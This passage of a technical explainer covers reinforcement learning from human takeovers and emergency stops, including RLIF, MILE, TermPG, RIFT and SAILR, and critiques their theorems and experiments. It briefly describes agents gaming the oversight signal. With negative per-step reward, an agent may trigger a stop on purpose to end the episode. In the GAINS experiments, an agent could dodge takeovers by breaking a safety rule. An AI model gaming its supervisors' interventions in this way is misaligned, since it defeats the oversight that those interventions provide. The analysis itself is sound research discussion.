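The stops reduce the agent's loss while it learns because it has fewer states to explore. For one well-studied algorithm, the known upper bound on this loss is √(H·S·A·T) + H²·S²·A, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and T the total number of steps. If stops exclude half the states, the first term falls by 29% and the second by 75%.

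The best policy may need a state that the stops put out of bounds. But if the known states include every state the expert visits, the best policy with stops is still at least as good as the expert. The expert never triggers a stop, so it earns the same reward with or without stops. The best policy with stops earns at least that much, and because a stop can only take reward away, it does at least as well when the stops are removed.

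The argument that a takeover penalizes the agent by cutting off future reward requires rewards that are never negative. If the agent receives −1 per step, ending the episode spares it further negative reward, so its best policy may be to leave the known states immediately and trigger a takeover.

If the supervisor also excludes some states that the expert does visit, the agent's loss in reward relative to the expert is at most H, the number of steps in an episode, times the sum of the probabilities that the expert visits each of those states in an episode. For example, if an episode has 200 steps and these probabilities add up to 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 200. This bound only compares the agent with the expert. If the expert doesn't know a shortcut, the stops can keep the agent from ever finding it.

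Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on a small grid world with holes in the ice, where they ended the episode whenever the agent entered a state in the half that the expert visited least. Two standard algorithms learned far faster with these stops and ended up performing only slightly worse. Excluding too many states blocked the way to the goal. They also set upper and lower limits for a simulated pendulum and a two-legged running robot, based on the values that a good policy had stayed within. Without stops, the pendulum agent began by spinning as fast as it could, and many of the runners ended up scooting along on their backs. With stops, both learned faster and more reliably, and the runners also finished with better policies. Programs triggered all of these stops, so the results don't cover human supervisors, who can get tired or intervene late.

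Ending episodes early doesn't always speed up learning. *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016) compared four rules for ending episodes in a racing simulator, and the car learned fastest when neither leaving the track nor getting stuck ended the episode. It could then complete a lap in its first episode and see the whole track. A car that always restarts after its first mistake gets little practice on the later bends. The result comes from a single simulated setup, but it shows a drawback of ending episodes early that can't be seen by counting the states it excludes.

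The known states usually include the starting position, so a robot that never moves doesn't trigger a stop. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest making this set of states depend on time, so that the starting position is allowed only as long as the expert might still be there. Another version ends the episode if the agent visits a state more often than the expert did. Either rule would end the episode for a robot that stays where it started.

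### When the discomfort has built up

An emergency stop responds to where the agent is now. A passenger in a self-driving car may instead put up with several sharp lane changes before losing patience. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer like this. Every action has a hidden cost c, and the probability that the observer ends the episode at step h is

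1 / (1 + exp(b − (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h)))

The number b determines how patient the observer is. Take b = 5, a cost of 1 for a sharp lane change and 0 for smooth driving:

| Sharp lane changes so far | Probability of a stop at the next smooth step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 88% |

After five sharp lane changes, the car faces a 50% chance of a stop at each further step, even if it now drives perfectly. A penalty on the last action would then often punish smooth driving. Temporal-difference updates could pass the blame back to the lane changes, but the camera images don't show how annoyed the passenger is. The same image and the same action sometimes lead to a stop and sometimes don't, and the Q-function can only learn the average. (Spreading the penalty over several earlier steps would catch some of the lane changes along with the smooth driving between them.)

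Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore estimate the hidden costs and add their running total C to the state. Steps without a stop help with the estimate too, since a passenger who stays calm after a lane change probably doesn't mind it much. The agent then uses the probability of a stop, ρ(C), in its update:

Q(s, a, C) = r + (1 − ρ(C)) × expected Q at the next step

The factor 1 − ρ(C), where ρ(C) is the probability of a stop, takes the place of the discount factor. A constant 1% chance of a stop has the same effect as a discount of 0.99, and after five lane changes the factor drops to 0.5. The agent needs no penalty for a stop because it already loses the rest of its task reward when one happens.

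They prove that, for a version of this method with finitely many states, the total loss over K episodes compared with the best possible policy grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. But the bound also includes a factor of the episode length to the power 4.25, which is about 300 million for 100 steps. Even if all the other factors were 1, the bound on the average loss would fall below 100, the most that an episode can earn, only after about 10¹³ episodes. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can learn what bothers the observer from stops alone, but it doesn't show that the agent can do so in a reasonable time.

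The practical version, TermPG, uses neural networks to estimate the costs and assumes that the passenger forgets old mistakes. In a driving game, the agent earned rewards for overtaking. One simulated passenger disliked the car picking up coins. For a second, more realistic passenger, the researchers asked five people to stop recorded drives in situations of "continual discomfort" and trained a model on the 512 stops.

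| Method | Reward, coin passenger | Reward, passenger modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method that ignores stops | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 1.5 |
| The same with a fixed penalty at a stop | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 1.7 |
| TermPG | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| TermPG with a penalty for the estimated total cost at every step | 6.0 ± 0.8 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |

With the coin passenger, the fixed penalty hardly helped and TermPG did much better, but the test favoured TermPG because this passenger followed the formula it assumes. With the passenger modelled on people, the fixed penalty brought most of the improvement, and TermPG's remaining lead is well within the spread across the five training runs. The extra penalty at every step helped a lot with one passenger and hurt with the other. So blaming the last action is wrong in principle if discomfort builds up, but it is less clear how much this matters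 with real people.

### Stopping the run without a zero

Designers can end a practice run without teaching the agent that no more rewards would have followed. Many runs end only because the time is up, and a car that is driving well then would have kept earning rewards. *Formula RL* (2021) compared two targets for such endings in a racing simulator, the last reward alone and the last reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The version that included the future value reached a higher maximum.

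The same choice exists for takeovers. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, fine-tune an existing policy with −1 for each emergency stop. Their method, RIFT, also keeps the new policy close to the old one. The run ends at a stop, but the target is −1 + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the state in which the supervisor stopped the agent. The agent therefore pays the penalty without also losing its whole future. (The estimate may be poor if runs rarely continue beyond that state.)

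One RIFT experiment, in a simulated lunar landing, set the reward for a stop to zero and used ordinary termination. The agent learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed, although fine-tuning with no penalty should have left the policy unchanged. RIFT's objective also contains terms at every step for staying close to the old policy and for keeping some randomness in the actions, and a stop cut these off. A designer who checks only the reward function can overlook such terms and mistake this for the case of 0 per step, where termination should teach nothing.

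Keeping the future value doesn't bring back the data that a stop prevents. If the supervisor misses a bad action, the run continues and the average penalty for that action is a little weaker. If the supervisor stops the agent for no reason, the agent sees nothing of what would have come next. Pronovost and colleagues simulated both errors:

| Error rate | RIFT's success with missed stops | RIFT's success with false stops |
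|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | 91% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

Missed stops are measured per bad step and false stops per run of normal length, so the two columns are not on the same scale. A 90% rate of false stops per run can come from a small chance of error at each of several hundred steps. RIFT still performed well with both kinds of error until they became extreme, though its supervisors were programs.

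Other recent robot-learning systems let the episode continue after a takeover. *Res-HIL* allows several takeovers in one episode and penalises them only up to a set number. RLIF also continues the episode, so its agent sees what happens after the person steps in.

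## How does reinforcement learning via intervention feedback work?

RLIF leaves the learning algorithm as it is and changes only the rewards in its data. Luo and colleagues presented the method in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Train the policy on all the data so far. Before the first round, the designers can put in a few demonstrations, with every reward set to 0.
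2. Run the policy while a person watches. The person can take over several times in an episode, for a few steps each time.
3. Give a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step.
4. Add all the steps to the data, including the ones the person controlled, and start the next round.

Luo and colleagues ran 100 rounds of five episodes each in simulation. HG-DAgger follows nearly the same loop, so someone who already supervises a robot for HG-DAgger could do so in the same way for RLIF.

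### The labels in one episode

For example, a robot arm might have to put a peg into a hole, choosing an action ten times per second. The operator takes control by touching a 3D mouse. Here is an invented episode, much shorter than a real one. The last column shows the Q-values after many updates, assuming they all start at 0, γ is 0.99, and the policy would still make the same moves.

| Step | In control | What happens | Reward | Q-value |
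|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Moves towards the board | 0 | −0.97 |
| 2 | Agent | Drifts to the left | 0 | −0.98 |
| 3 | Agent | Lowers the peg beside the hole | 0 | −0.99 |
| 4 | Agent | Pushes the peg against the board | −1 | −1 |
| 5–7 | Operator | Lifts the peg and moves it over the hole | 0 | 0 |
| 8–10 | Agent | Lowers the peg into the hole | 0 | 0 |

The system can label step 4 only after it detects whether the operator touches the mouse at step 5. The successful insertion at step 10 receives no reward.

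No reward is above 0, so 0 is the best value an action can have. The operator's lift has this value because no further takeover followed it. If the agent has pushed on in similar positions before and triggered takeovers, pushing has a negative value there, and the policy shifts towards lifting. It would shift equally towards any other move that avoids takeovers. If the operator's correction is so clumsy that they soon have to step in again, its value falls too, whereas HG-DAgger would still copy it.

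In the published pseudocode, "intervenes" could cover every step on which the operator is in control, in which case the operator's own actions at steps 5 and 6 would also receive the −1. In the robot trials, though, Luo and colleagues describe the takeover as the moment when the operator touches the mouse, and they penalise the step before it, as in the table.

### Why the choice of learning algorithm matters

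To update its value estimate for step 4, the agent needs the value of the action it would take in the state where the operator took over. The data contain only the operator's action in that state, so the Q-network has to estimate the value of the agent's own action from similar situations. Its errors don't cancel out, because the policy favours whichever action has the highest estimate, and an overrated action stays overrated until the agent tries it.

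Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, observed this kind of overestimation when they trained robots with human takeovers. The robots often returned to bad positions even after repeated corrections. The team suspects several causes, including the difference between the person's actions and the agent's, and the large number of updates per step of new data.

Luo and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could learn from old demonstrations and imperfect corrections and still improve quickly with new practice. They chose RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which had already learned robot tasks from little experience. It builds on soft actor-critic, an off-policy method in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their Q-values. RLPD trains several critics so that any one critic's errors matter less. It also normalises the signals inside the networks,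 which helps keep estimates for unfamiliar actions from diverging.

RLPD also makes many updates for each step of practice. The real robot used four per step, or 200 for a full five-second episode, and the simulated tasks used between one and fifteen. This number could be hard to choose in practice, because a designer without a task reward has no score to tune it against.

Luo and colleagues also ran implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method designed for fixed datasets. With the same rule for takeovers, IQL averaged 43, 38 and 27 on three simulated tasks, while RLIF with RLPD averaged 78, 104 and 109. RLIF can in principle run on many algorithms, but its good results depend heavily on using a suitable one. They call this a limitation because learning from a mixture of the agent's own data and other people's is not necessarily easy.

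### A program in the role of the person

A hundred rounds with a real person on every task would take a long time, so most of the experiments used a simulated intervener. The driver is a policy called the expert, and the judge is the Q-function of a separate reference policy. In state s, the probability of a takeover is

- β, if Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ
- 1 − β, otherwise

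The researchers set β to about 0.95. Suppose the tolerance δ is 5 and the judge values the expert's action at 100. The intervener takes over with a probability of 95% if the judge values the agent's action at 93, but only 5% if it values that action at 97. The agent never sees these values and learns only from the takeovers.

The intervener overlooks 5% of bad actions and objects to 5% of acceptable ones. Over 50 steps, even an agent that never makes a mistake has a 92% chance of at least one unjustified takeover. An agent can still learn because the average reward is -0.95 for a bad action and only -0.05 for an acceptable one.

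In practice, Luo and colleagues found a relative threshold effective. The intervener steps in with probability β if

0.97 × Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action)

If the expert's action is worth 200, the rule tolerates a shortfall of 6, and if it is worth 20, a shortfall of 0.6. A designer can therefore keep the same δ when the scale of rewards changes, but the rule only makes sense for positive values. If both actions are worth −100, the left side is −97, which is greater than −100, so the intervener objects to an agent that does exactly what the expert would do.

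The rule also fits the −1 label a little awkwardly. In a literal reading, the judge rates the action the agent is about to take, and the takeover replaces that action, but the penalty goes to the action before it. The agent then learns to avoid states where it would choose badly, but gets no direct record of what was wrong with the choice. The mismatch is smaller when a person reacts to what the robot has just done.

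Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not behave like this model. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared such a rule with records of real takeovers and found that it predicted them poorly.

### Results with good and bad experts

The main experiments used three standard simulated tasks. In the pen task, a robotic hand with 24 joints turns a pen to a given orientation, and the score is the percentage of successes. In Hopper and Walker2d, a one-legged robot and a two-legged robot, respectively, have to move forward, and scores are scaled so that 100 matches a reference expert.

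| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90% | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen | 40% | 81 | 60 | 36 |
| Pen | 10% | 64 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker2d | 110% | 109 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 100 | 45 | 20 |
| Walker2d | 20% | 103 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108 | 41 | 39 |
| Hopper | 15% | 108 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF's scores on the walking tasks hardly depend on the expert's skill. The imitation methods score much lower with worse experts, as one would expect from copying. With the worst experts, HG-DAgger did worse than using no expert at all, scoring well below a policy that only imitated the starting demonstrations, which scored 44 on Walker2d and 65 on Hopper.

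But the "20%" in the table describes only the driver. In all three Walker2d rows, the judge's Q-function came from the data of an expert at 110%, and scores fell considerably with weaker judges. The timing of the takeovers therefore gave RLIF information that HG-DAgger never received. In the HG-DAgger runs, the intervener stepped in when the agent's action differed too much from the expert's, so with a bad expert both the timing and the corrections were bad. The comparison is good evidence that RLIF can learn from someone who judges well but drives badly, but it is little evidence about learning from an expert who is bad at both.

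The gap at the top level is also suspicious because HG-DAgger scored only 54 while copying a Walker2d expert at the 110% level. The amount of expert control seems to matter a lot. In another run, the same expert took over at random and controlled 85% of the steps, and HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF's 109. So imitation works at least as well as RLIF when a very good expert is available and has plenty of time in control.

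Luo and colleagues describe RLIF as two to three times better on average than the best DAgger variant, but the averages in their results give factors of 1.4 for the pen, 1.5 for Walker2d and 2.1 for Hopper. The lead is still substantial and grows as the driver gets worse. The pen results are also noisier, with a spread of 18 points around the score of 64.

### Twenty minutes with a real robot

In the robot trials, a person experienced with the system decided when to step in, without a trained Q-function. A Franka arm with seven joints had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm and, in a second task, hook onto a folded cloth and pull it open. The agent used images from two cameras at the end of the arm, processed by a vision network that other researchers had pretrained on photographs. The data for each task started with five suboptimal demonstrations.

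| Task | Training | Successes in 20 test trials |
|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 6 rounds, about 20 minutes | 20 |
| Cloth unfolding | 7 rounds | 19 |

The 20 minutes include resetting the robot, computation and all planned stops, which is impressively fast for a task that depends on contact between hard parts. The simulations left open whether RLIF could work without a trained Q-function to decide when to intervene. On these two tasks, a person's sense of when the robot was doing badly was enough.

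Twenty trials can't establish that the robot is reliable, however. A robot with a true success rate of 86% would still pass all 20 about one time in twenty. Both tasks also took at most five seconds per attempt, and the operator knew what the method needed. It is less clear how the method would do with an untrained operator or a task that takes several minutes.

Luo and colleagues also point out a disadvantage of RLIF, which is that it has to let an unfinished policy take control, while plain imitation can learn from recordings alone. A human supervisor makes this less dangerous, but they leave the question of its safety to future work.

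### How RLIF does in other researchers' tests

Most of the independent evidence on RLIF comes from papers that use it as a baseline for a new method. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than its competitors, so these results probably understate what RLIF can do. For the same reason, the results in the original RLIF paper may overstate it.

The AGSA experiments by Xue and colleagues come closest to repeating the simulations. With different simulated humans, RLIF scored somewhat lower on Hopper and Walker2d than in the original paper. It scored very low on HalfCheetah, a robot the original paper didn't include, so similar results may not hold for every walking robot.

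#### MILE

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, started from the same observation as RLIF, that the decision to take over carries information, but used it for imitation. Their method, model-based intervention learning, describes when people step in with a formula:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a′) − c)

Here a is the action the person would take, a′ stands for the actions they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With c = 1, the person has a 16% chance of taking over if their own action is no better than the one they expect, 50% if it is better by 1, and 98% if it is better by 3.

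RLIF's simulated intervener compares the expert's action with the agent's actual action, and its probability of intervening jumps from 5% to 95% at a threshold. In MILE, the person can only guess what the robot will do next, which is more realistic for a moving robot.

Korkmaz and Bıyık remove the unknown Q-function from the takeover formula by assuming that people choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). The difference between two Q-values then equals the difference between the logarithms of the two actions' probabilities. This leaves only the person's policy and their expectations of the robot in the formula, and the system represents each with a neural network. It trains both networks to predict when the person took over, and also trains the policy to predict what the person did. The system also learns from steps without a takeover, because they suggest that the person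 considered the robot's behaviour acceptable. It uses no reward and no trial and error, so the policy can learn from very few episodes.

One study compared MILE with RLIF and several imitation methods on a lunar landing game and three simulated robot-arm tasks. MILE practised for 15 episodes, and the other methods trained until they had seen the same number of takeovers. RLIF matched MILE at inserting a peg but gave unreliable results on the other tasks, possibly because it had too little data. On a drawer-opening task, RLIF still did worse than MILE even with five expert demonstrations in its starting data.

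The test suited MILE in two ways. The simulated person stepped in according to MILE's own formula, and the corrections came from a good expert, so RLIF's ability to cope with a bad driver was of little use. The test also used a very different amount of data from the 500 episodes RLIF had in its original simulations. Still, the comparison suggests that learning from a −1 is inefficient when a good driver is available and practice is scarce.

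Korkmaz and Bıyık left RLIF out of their real-robot comparison because the imitation methods had done somewhat better in simulation. MILE learned to put a block through a matching hole in a box with 80% success after four rounds of three episodes. In a study with ten people, its formula predicted takeovers better than an ordinary classifier. But the formula uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

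#### Tests with human timing

Zhang and colleagues let people decide when to intervene in four simulated tasks, while trained policies supplied the corrections. They added a +10 reward for success and a penalty for safety violations to RLIF's takeover penalty. On a hard task where the robot had to arrange boxes, their own method, GAINS, reached 94% success. The modified RLIF came second, with GAINS ahead of it by 44% and ahead of three methods that don't use a takeover penalty by 63% to 75%.

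RLIF did poorly when a real robot had to plug in a USB connector, despite its perfect score at peg insertion, which also requires a precise fit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operators reacted late or inaccurately because they couldn't see the contact well. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had people supervise simulated robots, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted practice, but so did their version of HIL-SERL, which has a task reward.

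Zhang and colleagues ran the original RLIF, with no task reward, on a cabinet-opening task. It kept up with their modified version for about 3,000 steps and then deteriorated quickly. They attribute this to the agent learning mainly to avoid takeovers, with nothing to guide it towards the goal.

The rules of the simulation may have contributed. The operator could intervene at most five times in each 50-step episode, so after the fifth takeover the agent could do anything without a penalty. A safety violation, such as leaving the workspace, ended the episode, and the original RLIF has no separate penalty for that. An agent that expects more takeovers can therefore avoid them by breaking a safety rule. Telling how much of the decline comes from the missing task reward would require a run with unlimited takeovers and no way to avoid them by breaking a safety rule.

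## What do the guarantees for imperfect interveners promise?

With a good judge, RLIF taught simulated robots to walk even when the driver could barely walk. Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why a bad driver need not limit the agent's performance. Their Theorem 6.3 bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. As stated, the theorem assumes that the driver is not much worse than the judge, but a weaker guarantee holds without that assumption.

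### What the theorem states

The theorem is about the task reward, which the agent never sees and which lies between 0 and 1 at every step. V stands for the discounted sum of task rewards that a policy can expect from the start of an episode. Then

V* − V_agent ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V* | Value of the best possible policy |
| V_agent | Value of the learned policy, provided no other policy would earn more under the takeover penalties |
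| V_ref | Value of the reference policy, whose Q-function the judge uses |
| V_exp | Value of the expert's policy, which drives after a takeover |
| δ | Tolerance, or how much worse than the comparison action the agent's action may be |
| ε | Share of steps on which the agent acts differently from the expert or from the reference policy, whichever share is larger (early steps count more, because of the discount) |

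Suppose γ is 0.99, so no policy can earn more than 100. The best policy earns 95, the reference policy 85 and the expert 40, so the reference policy falls short of the best by 10 and the expert by 55. The theorem uses only the smaller shortfall, so the expert's low return doesn't affect the bound. With a tolerance of 0.05 and an ε of 0.4, the last term is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.01 = 2. The agent therefore falls short by at most 10 + 2 = 12 and earns at least 83.

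Luo and colleagues assume that the intervener reacts correctly more often than not (β above 0.5) and that, apart from random errors, the intervener would interrupt neither the reference policy nor the expert's own policy. If both assumptions hold, random errors don't change which policy is best under the penalties.

### A small loss at every step

The last term comes from adding up small losses. Let the agent choose one action and then hand control to the reference policy for good. If the judge accepts the action, the Q-function of the reference policy rates it at most δ below the reference policy's own choice, so the detour costs at most δ. Now let the agent choose two actions before it hands over. The second costs at most another δ, discounted by γ. If the agent never hands over, the total is at most

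δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

An action that matches the reference policy's choice costs nothing, so only the share ε of the steps counts. This gives δε/(1 − γ).

The general form of this argument is the performance-difference lemma:

V_agent − V_ref = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [Q_ref(s, agent's action) − Q_ref(s, reference action)]

The average runs over the states that the agent itself visits, again with more weight on early ones. If the term in brackets is never below −δ, the agent does at most δ/(1 − γ) worse than the reference policy. The term can also be positive, and the lemma doesn't limit how much better the agent can do.

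A problem with one state and two actions illustrates the limit. At every step, the agent chooses between a good action with reward 1 and a bad action with reward 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always picking the good action gives a return of 10. The judge's policy picks it 80% of the time, so its expected return is 8, which is 2 below the optimum.

Picking the good action with probability x once and then following the judge's policy is worth x + 0.9 × 8, or x + 7.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the judge accepts anything worth at least 7.9, so x must be at least 0.7. An agent that picks the good action 70% of the time therefore gets no penalty, but it earns 7, which is 3 less than the optimum. The theorem gives the same shortfall, 2 + 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 3, where ε is 1 because the agent's probabilities differ from the judge's in the only state.

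Luo and colleagues use a problem like this to show that no tighter limit holds in general. But they set the agent's probability to the judge's *plus* δ, which here would give 90% and a shortfall of only 1. Their condition allows the agent's probability to be up to δ *below* the judge's, and the rest of their calculation works with a minus sign, so the plus is probably a slip.

The proof also makes a claim that is too strong. It limits the difference between the agent and the reference policy in both directions, so RLIF could never beat the judge by more than 1 in this example. But always picking the good action also brings no penalty, and it beats the judge by 2. The theorem doesn't need the limit on how much better the agent can be, and RLIF would be much less useful if that limit were real.

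The 70% policy avoids objections only because the judge rates action probabilities, whereas a person sees one action at a time. The bad action is worth 7.2, which is 0.8 less than the judge's average, so a judge who rated single actions would object to it every time. The agent would then learn to always pick the good action.

### Whose action sets the standard?

The proof and the experiments use different rules for takeovers. In the proof, the judge compares the agent's action with the *reference policy's* action, and a second test does the same with the expert's Q-function and the expert's action. In the experiments, the judge compares the agent's action with the *expert's* action. Luo and colleagues don't discuss this difference or its consequences, but the consequences are easy to work out in the example above.

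The example now includes a driver who picks the good action only 30% of the time. The judge's policy still picks it 80% of the time, and the tolerance is still 0.1.

| Agent picks the good action | Shortfall from 10 | Penalty if compared with the judge's own action | Penalty if compared with the driver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | No | No |
| 80%, like the judge's policy | 2 | No | No |
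| 70% | 3 | No | No |
| 30%, like the driver | 7 | Yes | No |
| 20% | 8 | Yes | No |

When the driver's action is the standard, the driver's own policy always passes, however bad it is. An agent slightly worse than the driver also passes. That agent falls short by 8, more than the theorem's maximum of 3, so the theorem as stated is false under the rule used in the experiments.

The same lemma gives a limit that does hold for this rule. Let κ be the most by which the judge's estimate for the driver's action can fall below its estimate for the reference policy's action. The agent then loses at most (δ + κ)/(1 − γ) to the reference policy, so a bad driver weakens the guarantee under this rule. In the example, κ is 0.5, the loss is at most 6, and the total shortfall is at most 8, as in the last row.

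The rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent will match a driver who is better than the judge. Suppose the driver can steer through a narrow gap that saves time, but the judge's policy would get stuck in it. The judge rates each action as if its own policy would take over afterwards, so it rates entering the gap below going around. An agent that goes around therefore gets a higher rating than the driver and receives no penalty for missing the shortcut.

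If the judge instead applies the proof's rule in practice and compares the agent with the reference policy, the assumption that nobody interrupts the expert becomes very restrictive. By the same lemma, an expert whom the judge never interrupts can't be worse than the reference policy by more than δ/(1 − γ), and the second test limits the difference in the other direction. In the example, the expert's value would have to lie between 7 and 9, close to the judge's 8. The 30% driver, who earns 3, doesn't qualify. The pairing that made RLIF's results so striking, a driver at 20% with a judge at 110%, doesn't qualify either unless the tolerance is very large.

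Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger because their upper limit on RLIF's shortfall is no higher than their limit on DAgger's. This doesn't follow, since DAgger's actual shortfall may be well below its limit. In their simulations, HG-DAgger did slightly better than RLIF when a very good Walker2d expert controlled most of the steps. The proof of their "DAgger" limit also describes an agent that learns from takeover rewards, with the expert as the judge, rather than one that learns by imitation. Finally, the comparison assumes the same ε in both limits, but RLIF's ε can be larger because it also counts disagreements with the reference policy.

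The guarantee relative to the judge survives all of this. If the judge compares the agent's action with what the reference policy would do, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) to the reference policy, and this holds for any driver, good or bad. Neither the second test nor the assumption about the expert is necessary for it. (It does treat the penalty as falling on the action that the judge objects to, whereas RLIF gives it to the step before.)

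The guarantee is weaker if the judge's value estimates are wrong. With errors of up to u, the agent can lose (δ + 2u)/(1 − γ), since the errors in the two ratings can add up. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and u = 0.05, the possible loss doubles from 10 to 20.

The agent may also not learn to avoid every justified takeover. If e is the expected discounted number of actions per episode that still exceed the tolerance, the loss can grow by as much as e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an e of 0.05 can add as much as 5 to the loss, and an e of 1 can add as much as 100, which is all the reward the agent could earn. This worst case could happen, since a single mistake can be a crash at the start of the drive.

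### How much the judge matters in practice

The value of a guarantee relative to the judge depends on how good the judge is. Luo and colleagues tested this on Walker2d by training the judge's Q-function on data from policies of three levels and pairing each resulting judge with three drivers.

| Driver's level | Judge at 10% | Judge at 60% | Judge at 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 79 ± 50 | 86 ± 19 | 109 ± 5 |
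| 70% | 39 ± 20 | 71 ± 22 | 100 ± 6 |
| 20% | 34 ± 10 | 67 ± 8 | 103 ± 2 |

(The results of this test list the middle driver at 40%, but the last score in that row is the one that the main results give for the 70% driver.)

With the 20% driver, the score triples from 34 to 103 as the judge improves. The driver's skill hardly matters with the best judge but seems to matter a lot with the worst, though that comparison is uncertain because the score of 79 has a spread of 50 points around it. Both patterns are better evidence for separating judge from driver than the theorem is.

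The agent's 34 is higher than the level of the judge or the driver, but lower than the 44 that plain imitation of the starting demonstrations achieved. With a judge this bad, the designers would have done better to ignore the takeovers and copy the demonstrations.

A better Q-function can help because it describes a better policy, and it may also be more accurate in the states the agent reaches. Luo and colleagues mention the second explanation, that poor data make the judge's estimates less reliable. Their experiment changes both at once, so it can't show which matters more.

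The scores in the right-hand column are also much better than theory would suggest. The experiments used a relative tolerance of 3%. With γ = 0.99, losing 3% of the reference policy's value at every step adds up to 0.03/0.01, or three times that value. The limit therefore guarantees nothing once the agent disagrees with the reference policy on a third of its steps, even if the judge uses the proof's rule. Under the rule that Luo and colleagues used, an agent as bad as the 20% driver would have received no penalty, yet the trained agent scored 103.

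One possible reason is the initial training data. No matter which driver later intervened, the Walker2d buffer started with ten runs from an expert-level dataset, compared with 50 each for the pen and Hopper tasks. Even without rewards, the Walker2d runs contained examples of good walking and the states it leads to. The published results don't separate the benefit of these runs from the benefit of the takeovers.

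Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF on a 6 × 6 grid, where exact calculation could replace neural networks. A hidden task reward favoured one route from corner to corner. After 20 rounds of five episodes, the agent's policy matched the best one along the route, although its values differed from the true ones. The theorem describes this kind of setting, but this is a single small grid with a narrow path to follow.

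### How much data the agent needs

The theorem assumes that training has already found the best policy under the takeover penalties. A second result concerns the amount of data this takes. For a problem with S states, some algorithm can get within e of the best possible *intervention* reward from roughly

S × C / ((1 − γ)³ × e²)

recorded steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The coverage coefficient C measures whether the data contain the right situations. For every state and action, one divides how often the best policy would use them by how often the expert does, and C is the largest of these ratios.

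Suppose the best policy spends 2% of its time in a doorway. C is at least 10 if the expert spends 0.2% of its time there, and at least 1,000 if the expert spends 0.002%. If the expert never goes there, C is infinite and the formula gives no limit. The guarantee therefore still depends on the expert's skill. The expert doesn't have to act well for RLIF to learn, but the formula gives a limit only if the expert at least passes through the places the best policy visits.

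For the grid of 36 squares, with γ = 0.99, C = 10 and e = 0.1, the formula gives 36 billion steps. RLIF learned its grid in 100 short episodes, so the formula's estimate is far too high to help anyone plan an experiment. The formula is more useful for showing that long horizons and poor coverage slow learning.

Luo and colleagues point out that this amount of data doesn't exceed what reinforcement learning would need with the true task reward. That is encouraging, but training on interventions optimizes the intervention reward, not the task reward. An agent within 0.1 of the best intervention reward can have a worst-case task loss up to 0.1/0.01 = 10 higher than that of an agent that has eliminated every justified takeover. Halving this extra loss takes four times as much data, because the data requirement scales with 1/e².

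The proof also assumes more data from the intervener than RLIF would usually collect. It treats β, the probability of a takeover after a *bad* action (about 0.95), as the intervener's share of all the data. When the agent acts well, takeovers begin on only about 5% of its steps, so the intervener's share falls to about 5%, or somewhat more if each takeover lasts several steps. With a 5% share, the part of the coverage that depends on the intervener is about 19 times worse than with a 95% share. The agent's own data may make up for this, but only if the agent visits the right states by itself.

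### A penalised ending beside a task reward

Stronger guarantees are possible when the agent also receives a task reward, because a takeover can then both penalize the agent and deprive it of the rest of its reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduced a method called SAILR that does both. The agent's records show the blocked action earning −1 and ending the episode, but in reality a program called the backup policy takes control and tries to keep the system safe.

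The judge in SAILR doesn't estimate task rewards. It estimates the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a certain action and the backup policy then drives. (As with rewards, the discount makes later accidents count for less.) It intervenes if

risk after the agent's action − risk after the backup policy's action > η

where η is a small tolerance. Suppose η is 1%. If the agent's action carries a risk of 4% and the backup policy's action one of 1%, the judge intervenes. If the car is already skidding and the risk is 90% either way, it doesn't, because the backup policy couldn't improve matters. A rule that reacted to the risk itself would intervene there for nothing.

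The theory treats an accident as final, so the agent can't leave an unsafe state and earns no reward there. The backup policy should be safe from the starting state, though it doesn't need to be safe everywhere or good at the task. The risk estimate must not fall more than σ below what the estimate for the next state implies.

If the learned policy is within e of the best one under these penalised rewards, two limits hold after the judge and the backup policy have gone:

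task loss compared with any other policy ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + e

risk ≤ estimated risk of the backup policy + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + e

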